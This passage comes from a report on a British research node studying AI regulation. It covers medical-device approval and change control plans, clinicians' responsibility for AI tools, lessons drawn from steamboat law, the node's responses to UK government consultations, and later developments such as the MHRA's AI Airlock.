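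They described responsibility as spread over a device's life. The manufacturer states the intended use, and benefits from keeping it narrow. The regulator's specialist thought that a device for monitoring "all aspects of diabetes" would need 20 years of evidence. The manufacturer must also document each design decision and its risks. In Britain and the EU, private companies known as approved or notified bodies then assess most devices, while the regulator watches for harm after release and prosecutes firms that break the rules. In the United States and Canada, the regulator certifies devices itself and has to compete with industry for staff who understand AI.

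Updates are the weak point in regulation. The MHRA proposed that manufacturers should set out planned changes in advance in a "predetermined change control plan". McGarry and colleagues saw a possible conflict with the AI Act, quoting its provision that systems that continue to learn do not count as modified. They omitted the condition, which the epistopics paper correctly notes, that the provider must have planned the changes in advance. The British and European approaches are therefore closer than McGarry and colleagues suggested. Under both, regulators still have to deal with series of small, permitted changes that together result in a different product.

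The paper is less useful on harm to patients. It cites Smith and Fotheringham's argument that the developer and the clinician should share the duty of care, but McGarry and colleagues interviewed no practising clinicians. Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson later did so for *The 'Wild West' of Medicine* (2025), which partly fills this gap. Bhargavi Ganesh was a doctoral student at Edinburgh under two of the Node's researchers, Stuart Anderson and Shannon Vallor, but the study acknowledges funding from Baillie Gifford, not the Node.

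The team interviewed 22 people in the United States and Britain, mostly radiologists and radiation oncology specialists. Almost all said that the clinician who uses an AI device is ultimately responsible for the patient. They were much less sure who should check that the device keeps working. Some named the hospital department, and others named a national body or an independent tester. One radiologist's hospital, lacking resources, trusted the vendor to report on its own product. Ganesh and colleagues saw a risk that clinicians would end up in a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for the position of someone blamed for a system they barely control.

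In the interviews, one hospital scientist described a radiologist who had mistaken a CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements, for proof that a tool would work on the hospital's own patients. In another case, an AI system reported a brain haemorrhage that a radiologist had ruled out. The treating doctor insisted on getting a second opinion in the middle of the night from a specialist at another centre. The radiologist was formally responsible for reading the scan, but the AI system's result had weakened the radiologist's authority.

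Vallor had planned a framework of responsibility for the Node, and she took up the same subject in a 2023 handbook chapter with Ganesh. The chapter discusses the responsibility gap, which was also the subject of Vallor's separate project, Making Systems Answer. According to Ganesh's summary in *Publications*, the chapter describes responsibility as a practice of care that those with power owe to those who are vulnerable to it. On this view, a gap is a reason to create a new duty and give it to somebody. Philosophers usually treat the gap as a puzzle about which person meets the conditions for blame.

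This fits the radiology findings well. No one has yet been given the job of monitoring a hospital's AI, so further analysis of the concept of responsibility won't identify who is responsible for it. The drawback is that several parties may hold power over the same patient, as the vendor, the hospital and the doctor do here, and placing a duty of care on each of them doesn't settle how a court should divide the damages.

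### Lessons from steamboats

Vallor and Ganesh used steamboats as one example of how a society creates such duties. Ganesh, Anderson and Vallor had discussed the case at more length in *If It Ain't Broke Don't Fix It* (2022), which won a best paper award at We Robot, an American conference on robot law and policy.

Boilers on American steamboats exploded often in the early nineteenth century. In April 1838 the Moselle blew up at Cincinnati, killing more than a hundred people. That July, Congress passed a law requiring inspections of hulls and boilers, but it gave inspectors few technical standards, and the explosions continued. A second law, in 1852, required pressure tests, limits on boiler pressure, and federal licences for pilots and engineers. But in 1865 the Sultana exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than a thousand people, many of them Union soldiers returning from prison camps.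 In 1871 Congress put the inspectors under a single national head and extended licensing to captains and mates.

According to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *CTMF PhD student receives Best Paper award at We Robot 2022 conference*, the award-winning paper concluded that regulation works by trial and error. A government can regulate a technology before fully understanding it and correct its first attempt later. The paper argued that AI needs independent government auditors and might benefit from licensing. It also described an advantage of countries having different rules. Britain learned from American steamboat law, and the United States borrowed engineering standards from Britain and France.

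*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) takes a gloomier view of the same history and classes all three steamboat laws as regulatory efforts that failed to prevent harms. The two readings are compatible, because the rules did improve, but this took 33 years and many people died in that time. Trial and error is a reasonable way to regulate only if the harm caused by mistakes is tolerable.

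The comparison with AI is also weak in some ways. Everyone notices when a boiler explodes, and an inspector can test it against a known pressure, but a person turned down by a biased hiring program may never find out about the bias. Ganesh (2024) named three further differences in *Policy Approaches for Building a Responsible Ecosystem*, a later report for a British research programme on responsible AI. Developers build on one another's open-source models, so it is hard to trace where a fault began. The same system can serve so many purposes that regulators struggle to define the illegitimate ones. AI also makes decisions about people one at a time, which makes it harder for them to contest those decisions in court or through politics. Ganesh warned that governments that rely too much on old policies may repeat old failures or overlook harms that earlier laws never covered.

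The steamboat paper is better described as related to the Node's work than as one of its outputs. Anderson and Vallor belonged to the Node, but Baillie Gifford funded Ganesh's doctorate. In *Who's Responsible Anyway*, its page about the doctoral project, the Centre for Technomoral Futures says only that the research "informed" work within the Node.

### The missing case studies

The Node had also promised full-cycle case studies of systems going through approval. Design Informatics lists five publications on its project page. Two describe the legal support system for vehicles, and the other three are the papers on the draft AI Act, epistopics and medical AI. None follows a named product from first design to a regulator's decision, and the list doesn't include Urquhart's planned toolkit.

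The list of five papers is incomplete. Urquhart is an author of all of them, and the Node's simulation research is missing. A case study could therefore have appeared elsewhere, though not in the simulation papers, because none of them describes taking a vehicle through an approval process.

The health study comes closest to documenting how a product gained approval. The manufacturer's team had already brought a machine-learning feature to market, so McGarry and colleagues could have asked what evidence the team submitted, what the regulator objected to, how long each stage took and what the team changed as a result. The published paper reports general lessons from that experience but doesn't identify the device or reconstruct its approval. A developer planning a similar product would learn what kinds of trouble to expect, but very little about how much evidence is enough.

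None of the five publications covers aviation, space or social care. The Node's aviation partners gave its researchers access to people who knew the approval process, but none of the five describes a system going through it. Social care is perhaps the more serious omission, because the Node had announced trials in that sector.

Crabtree and colleagues wrote that many of the project's partners did not want to go "on the record" about what they were doing with AI and the risks involved, which probably explains the gap. Commercial secrecy is a bigger problem for a case study than for an interview paper, because a case study loses most of its value without the details that identify the product. To get around this, regulators could make publication of an anonymised approval history a condition of entering a trial scheme, though some companies would then stay away.

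Ganesh and colleagues got people from 15 institutions to talk fairly openly by keeping their names and employers confidential. Their study starts when an approved device arrives at a hospital, which would be near the end of a full-cycle case study. Several of the hospitals had no settled plan for monitoring the device after that.

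## Advice to government and what followed the Node

Members of the Node and colleagues from elsewhere in the TAS programme jointly responded to two government consultations on how Britain should regulate AI, so neither response represents the Node's views alone.

### The first consultation

The UK government's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (July 2022) proposed to regulate AI according to its use. Each existing regulator would decide what its own sector needed, guided by principles common to all. The government wanted regulators to concentrate on real risks backed by clear evidence, so that the rules did not hold back useful products.

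Ten researchers replied on behalf of the Node and its sister project at Bristol, the Functionality node. In *A response to the call for evidence*, Onitiu, Ganesh and colleagues (2023) welcomed the plan and supported principles and governance structures that cut across sectors. They thought these could create legal certainty, help the public accept AI and encourage responsible development of generic tools that nobody was regulating. The point about generic tools is probably the strongest, because a chatbot that drafts essays, business letters and legal advice belongs to no particular sector, and regulators who each cover one sector can easily miss it. They also discussed enforcement and coordination between regulators. Without coordination, two regulators could read the same principle differently.

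The white paper that followed in March 2023 contained five cross-sector principles and a plan for a central team to coordinate regulators. The government had already proposed shared principles in the paper the researchers were answering, so the white paper does not show that their response changed anything.

### Lessons from medical devices

The response used the example of AI as a medical device, meaning AI software whose medical purpose brings it under medical device law. Four of the response's ten authors argued the case at more length in *Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance* (Gilbert, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), which the Node's grant supported. The paper compared how the EU, the United States and Britain regulate such software, drawing on two online workshops that the Node ran in January and April 2022. The workshops gave the Node some direct contact with health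 regulators, and also included clinicians, healthcare providers and lawyers.

Gilbert and colleagues based the paper's warning on the experience of the EU, which tightened its medical device law in 2017, partly because of scandals over faulty implants. The new law relied on private notified bodies to assess devices, but there were too few, so products waited for approval however safe they were. Gilbert and colleagues reported anecdotal evidence that companies had begun to seek American approval first. They saw a cycle in which weak rules lead to harm, public anger leads to strict rules, and shortages then lead to pressure to loosen the rules again.

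Their remedy was to treat a new regulation rather like a medical device. Legislators would state its intended purpose and assess its risks before passing it. An independent body would check it against performance requirements. Officials would then collect data on how it worked in practice and investigate the cause when something went wrong. In the EU's case, the first step would have meant asking whether enough companies were likely to become notified bodies. Gilbert and colleagues admitted that this would have been hard to predict, and that an independent overseer adds complexity.

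They were more positive about the United States, where a single agency, the FDA, studies a new technology, consults on draft guidance and chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk software. The FDA also introduced the predetermined change control plan that the MHRA later proposed. The plan sets out which changes a manufacturer may make and how it will make and test them. A company that sells eye-screening software might, for example, get advance approval to retrain it for a new camera, provided the retrained version finds at least as much disease in a fixed set of test images. The company could then release the update without a new application.

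In the US, the FDA ran a pilot with nine companies, including Apple, Samsung and Fitbit, in which it assessed each company's "culture of quality" and relied less on examining individual products. Few devices entered the pilot, and in 2022 the FDA concluded that a new approach of this kind would need a change in the law. That conclusion is in tension with the paper's preference for flexible guidance over new legislation in Europe. Stephen Gilbert, who wrote the paper's first draft, declared consultancy work and share options at Ada Health, a digital health company. Companies in that industry stand to gain from lighter rules, although his argument may still be right.

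Gilbert and colleagues liked Britain's mixture of ideas borrowed from abroad. But they thought a company might find Britain a good place to launch a product and then face unexpectedly large hurdles to getting it approved in the EU.

### The white paper and the government's answer

The Hub coordinated the programme's response to the 2023 white paper. That response, *AI regulation* (Krook, Downer and colleagues, 2023), had 14 authors, four of them from the Node: Ramamoorthy, Anderson, Williams and Li. Its sections are unsigned, so it is unclear which proposals were theirs. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) replied to all respondents in February 2024, after receiving 409 written submissions. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), DSIT shared many of the Hub's concerns but postponed most of the legal changes the Hub wanted.

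The two differed on redress, or how someone harmed by an AI system can get a decision changed or receive compensation. Krook and colleagues pointed out that people who want to challenge AI often have to use data protection rights, which each person must enforce alone. A worker may not know that software ranked the staff, and may be unable to afford a lawyer. Krook and colleagues therefore wanted continuous monitoring and independent checks that would not depend on a victim coming forward. They also proposed an AI version of the Yellow Card scheme, through which people report problems with medicines and medical devices to the MHRA. One of their examples was Australia's Robodebt scheme, which miscalculated welfare recipients' incomes and sent out false debt notices for several years.

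Over half of those who answered DSIT's question on redress also thought the existing routes were inadequate. DSIT replied that regulators were already applying its principle of "contestability and redress", which includes making existing routes clearer, and that it was still studying liability. This is a weak answer to the Hub's complaint, because a clearer explanation of how to sue does little to help someone who doesn't know an algorithm was involved.

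The disagreement was narrower over whether the law should require regulators to take account of the five principles. Krook and colleagues supported a duty but worried that a fixed one would make it harder for regulators to adapt, so they asked for exceptions and periodic reviews. Most respondents also supported a duty. DSIT had the same worry about adaptability and so kept the principles voluntary for the time being. It asked 14 regulators to publish updates on their plans for AI to help it decide whether a duty was necessary. That was a reasonable way to gather evidence, though regulators have less reason to change their plans if they have no duty to take account of the principles.

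#### Who pays when nobody is clearly at fault

Krook and colleagues did not think existing law would divide responsibility for AI fairly. For example, a hospital might use a language model that one company developed and another adapted to summarise doctors' notes. If a summary leaves out a patient's allergy, the patient's lawyers may have to show who was careless, and the developer, the company that adapted the model and the hospital can each blame the other two.

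The response listed several ways around this. Under strict liability, the law picks a party that must pay whether or not it was careless. Compulsory insurance makes it more likely that this party has the money. A compensation fund can pay the victim even if nobody can work out who caused the harm. The response cited the oil pollution fund, the fund for victims of the 11 September attacks and New Zealand's compensation scheme as examples. It also called for systems to keep records that investigators could use to trace a fault, and suggested that an independent party might check a product when it passes from the developer to the organisation using it.

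These schemes help victims but affect safety differently. If every developer pays the same amount into a fund, a careless one has less reason to improve. An insurer can charge a riskier company more, but it usually needs past claims to set the price, and a new kind of AI has few or none. The response did not specify who should pay into a fund or which systems would be risky enough to need one.

One of the response's proposals, to pool the risk among those involved, clearly came from Smith and Fotheringham's work on sharing the duty of care, which the response cited. Helen Smith, who belonged to the Functionality node, co-wrote the response.

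A majority of respondents agreed with the Hub that existing law would not allocate responsibility fairly. DSIT said there was no easy answer and that it would begin with the developers of the most capable general-purpose systems. It was considering permits, licences and changes to existing law for these developers, among other measures. Its answer on legal responsibility did not take up compulsory insurance or compensation funds.

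#### Foundation models

Foundation models are AI models, trained on very large amounts of data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Krook and colleagues thought the government's light-touch approach would let the companies building these models interpret the principles to suit their business. They wanted companies to document the training data and the models' performance and likely effects before release. Independent auditors would then say whether each model met a safety standard.

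They proposed the Digital Markets Unit as the regulator. This was an odd choice, because the government had set up the unit to deal with the market power of large technology companies, and testing whether a model is safe requires different skills. They did ask for the unit to have more resources.

DSIT came closest to the Hub on this subject. It accepted that existing rules were unlikely to affect the developers of highly capable general-purpose models enough to reduce the risks, and made a case for binding requirements on those developers. But it would not legislate yet, because it feared that rules written before anyone properly understood the risks would hold back useful products and be hard to adapt.

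The Hub and the government also saw a use for measuring compute, the processing power that goes into a model. Krook and colleagues were mostly interested in energy use and the advantage that computing power gives rich companies. DSIT wanted a rough indication of how capable a model might be before anyone could test it. Half of those who answered the question about compute thought it was an inadequate basis for deciding which models to regulate. DSIT initially proposed combining it with scores on capability tests.

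#### Regulators without enough experts

On 22 May 2023 the Hub held a workshop for regulators from several industries, who repeatedly said that they had too few technical experts on AI. Krook and colleagues therefore doubted that a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, would work well until regulators had recruited more experts. They recommended hiring, training and more contact with academic researchers.

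The response omits how many regulators attended and how many vacancies they had, and any public body has a reason to say it needs more staff. But DSIT's own consultation supports the complaint, since more than a quarter of the regulators that answered a question about support said more AI expertise would help them.

DSIT announced £10 million for regulators to build their skills and tools. Split equally among the 14 regulators that DSIT had asked for updates, this would be about £700,000 each, enough to fund a small team for a few years. The Node's partner, the Civil Aviation Authority, was not one of the 14, although DSIT noted that the authority was already working on an AI strategy.

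The Hub had also asked the government to add the MHRA, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and others to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four regulators. DSIT instead funded a pilot advice service run by the four existing members and promised a separate steering committee of officials and key regulators.

#### Did the advice make a difference?

In its reply, DSIT does not credit any decision to the Hub's response. Its published list of respondents names only people and organisations that used the online survey and agreed to appear. The Hub is not on the list, but it could have responded by email. The University of Edinburgh appears twice, but nothing connects either entry to the Node. The £10 million matches what the Hub asked for, but regulators were also asking for it.

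The reply mentions the Hub in one commitment, UKRI's promise to improve links between regulators and the researchers it funds. DSIT gave the Hub and Responsible AI UK, a newer programme, as examples. This shows the government saw the Hub as a useful source of expertise, but it isn't evidence about the Node in particular.

### British AI regulation in 2026

Britain has no general AI law. According to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), regulators still rely on existing law in areas such as data protection, product safety and employment. A government spokesperson said in September that existing law might not always be enough as AI becomes more capable. In the same month, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, listed problems with existing protections, including three that the Hub had raised in 2023: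 the lack of an effective remedy, uncertain legal liability and fragmented regulation.

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that ministers had found it hard to agree on how far new rules should go. Later that month, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) described a clause that the government had proposed for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give ministers broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This would provide some of the outside scrutiny that Krook and colleagues wanted, but a power to test a model is weaker than a rule that every model must pass a test before release.

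Britain is unlikely to pass a dedicated AI law soon. The government intends to seek international agreement on safeguards first, using its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In 2024, DSIT argued that Britain should understand the risks before legislating. Waiting for international agreement is a different reason for delay, and it makes the timetable depend partly on other countries.

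### New rules for medical AI

Medical AI has received more detailed attention. The UK government's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) answered a report by the Regulatory Horizons Council, an expert committee that advises ministers on new technology. The government accepted all 15 recommendations, as HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025) reported. Two years earlier, Krook and colleagues had asked whether the Council's advice to regulators was working.

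The MHRA has also been trying out its rules on real products. In a 2021 consultation, it suggested an "airlock" rule, which would let new software reach patients early but keep it under the restrictions for high-risk devices until its risks became clear. The government put that idea on hold, but the MHRA later used the name for a sandbox, the AI Airlock. The MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) describes the second phase, which drew 51 applicants. The chosen products included software for summarising clinical notes, diagnosing cancer, detecting rare eye diseases and managing obesity.

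The MHRA used them to study how a product's intended purpose changes over its life, how to check generative AI, how change control plans and monitoring after release should work, and how to evaluate AI in laboratory tests. It concluded that regulation should be more dynamic and follow a device throughout its life. McGarry and colleagues had found similar problems in their interviews, but the MHRA could work on them directly with the companies. The Airlock is therefore close to what the Node had hoped its full-cycle case studies would achieve.

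In September 2025 the MHRA announced a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. In a survey reported by Medical Device Network, half of the respondents wanted substantial revision of the medical device rules for AI, and another 21% wanted a complete overhaul. The Commission's call for evidence, MHRA's *Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2025), ran from 18 December 2025 to 2 February 2026. The Commission asked how to divide liability and responsibility among organisations in the AI supply chain, and how device regulation should fit with the separate oversight of health professionals and health services.

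The second question matters for the hospitals that had no settled plan for monitoring their AI, because a new rule that applied only to manufacturers would not make anyone at the hospital responsible for monitoring it.

### After the grant

Published end dates for the Node include April 2023, April 2024 and October 2024. April 2024 fits best, because the nodes' 42 months of funding, counted from the start of November 2020, run to the end of that month. Gilbert and colleagues also date the grant to 2020 to 2024, which rules out 2023. The October date would require a six-month extension.

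The Hub's leader, Sarvapali (Gopal) Ramchurn, went on to lead the programme's most visible successor, Responsible AI UK, which UKRI launched in 2023 with £31 million. The two programmes overlapped, and DSIT listed both as current investments in February 2024. Having the same leader made it easier to keep the Hub's contacts with regulators and companies, but it does not mean that the Node's research continued under Responsible AI UK.

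The Node's own work continued mainly through individual people and teams, including Ramamoorthy at GAIL, the LeSAC team with its research on cars that cross borders, and Ganesh with the 2024 policy report.
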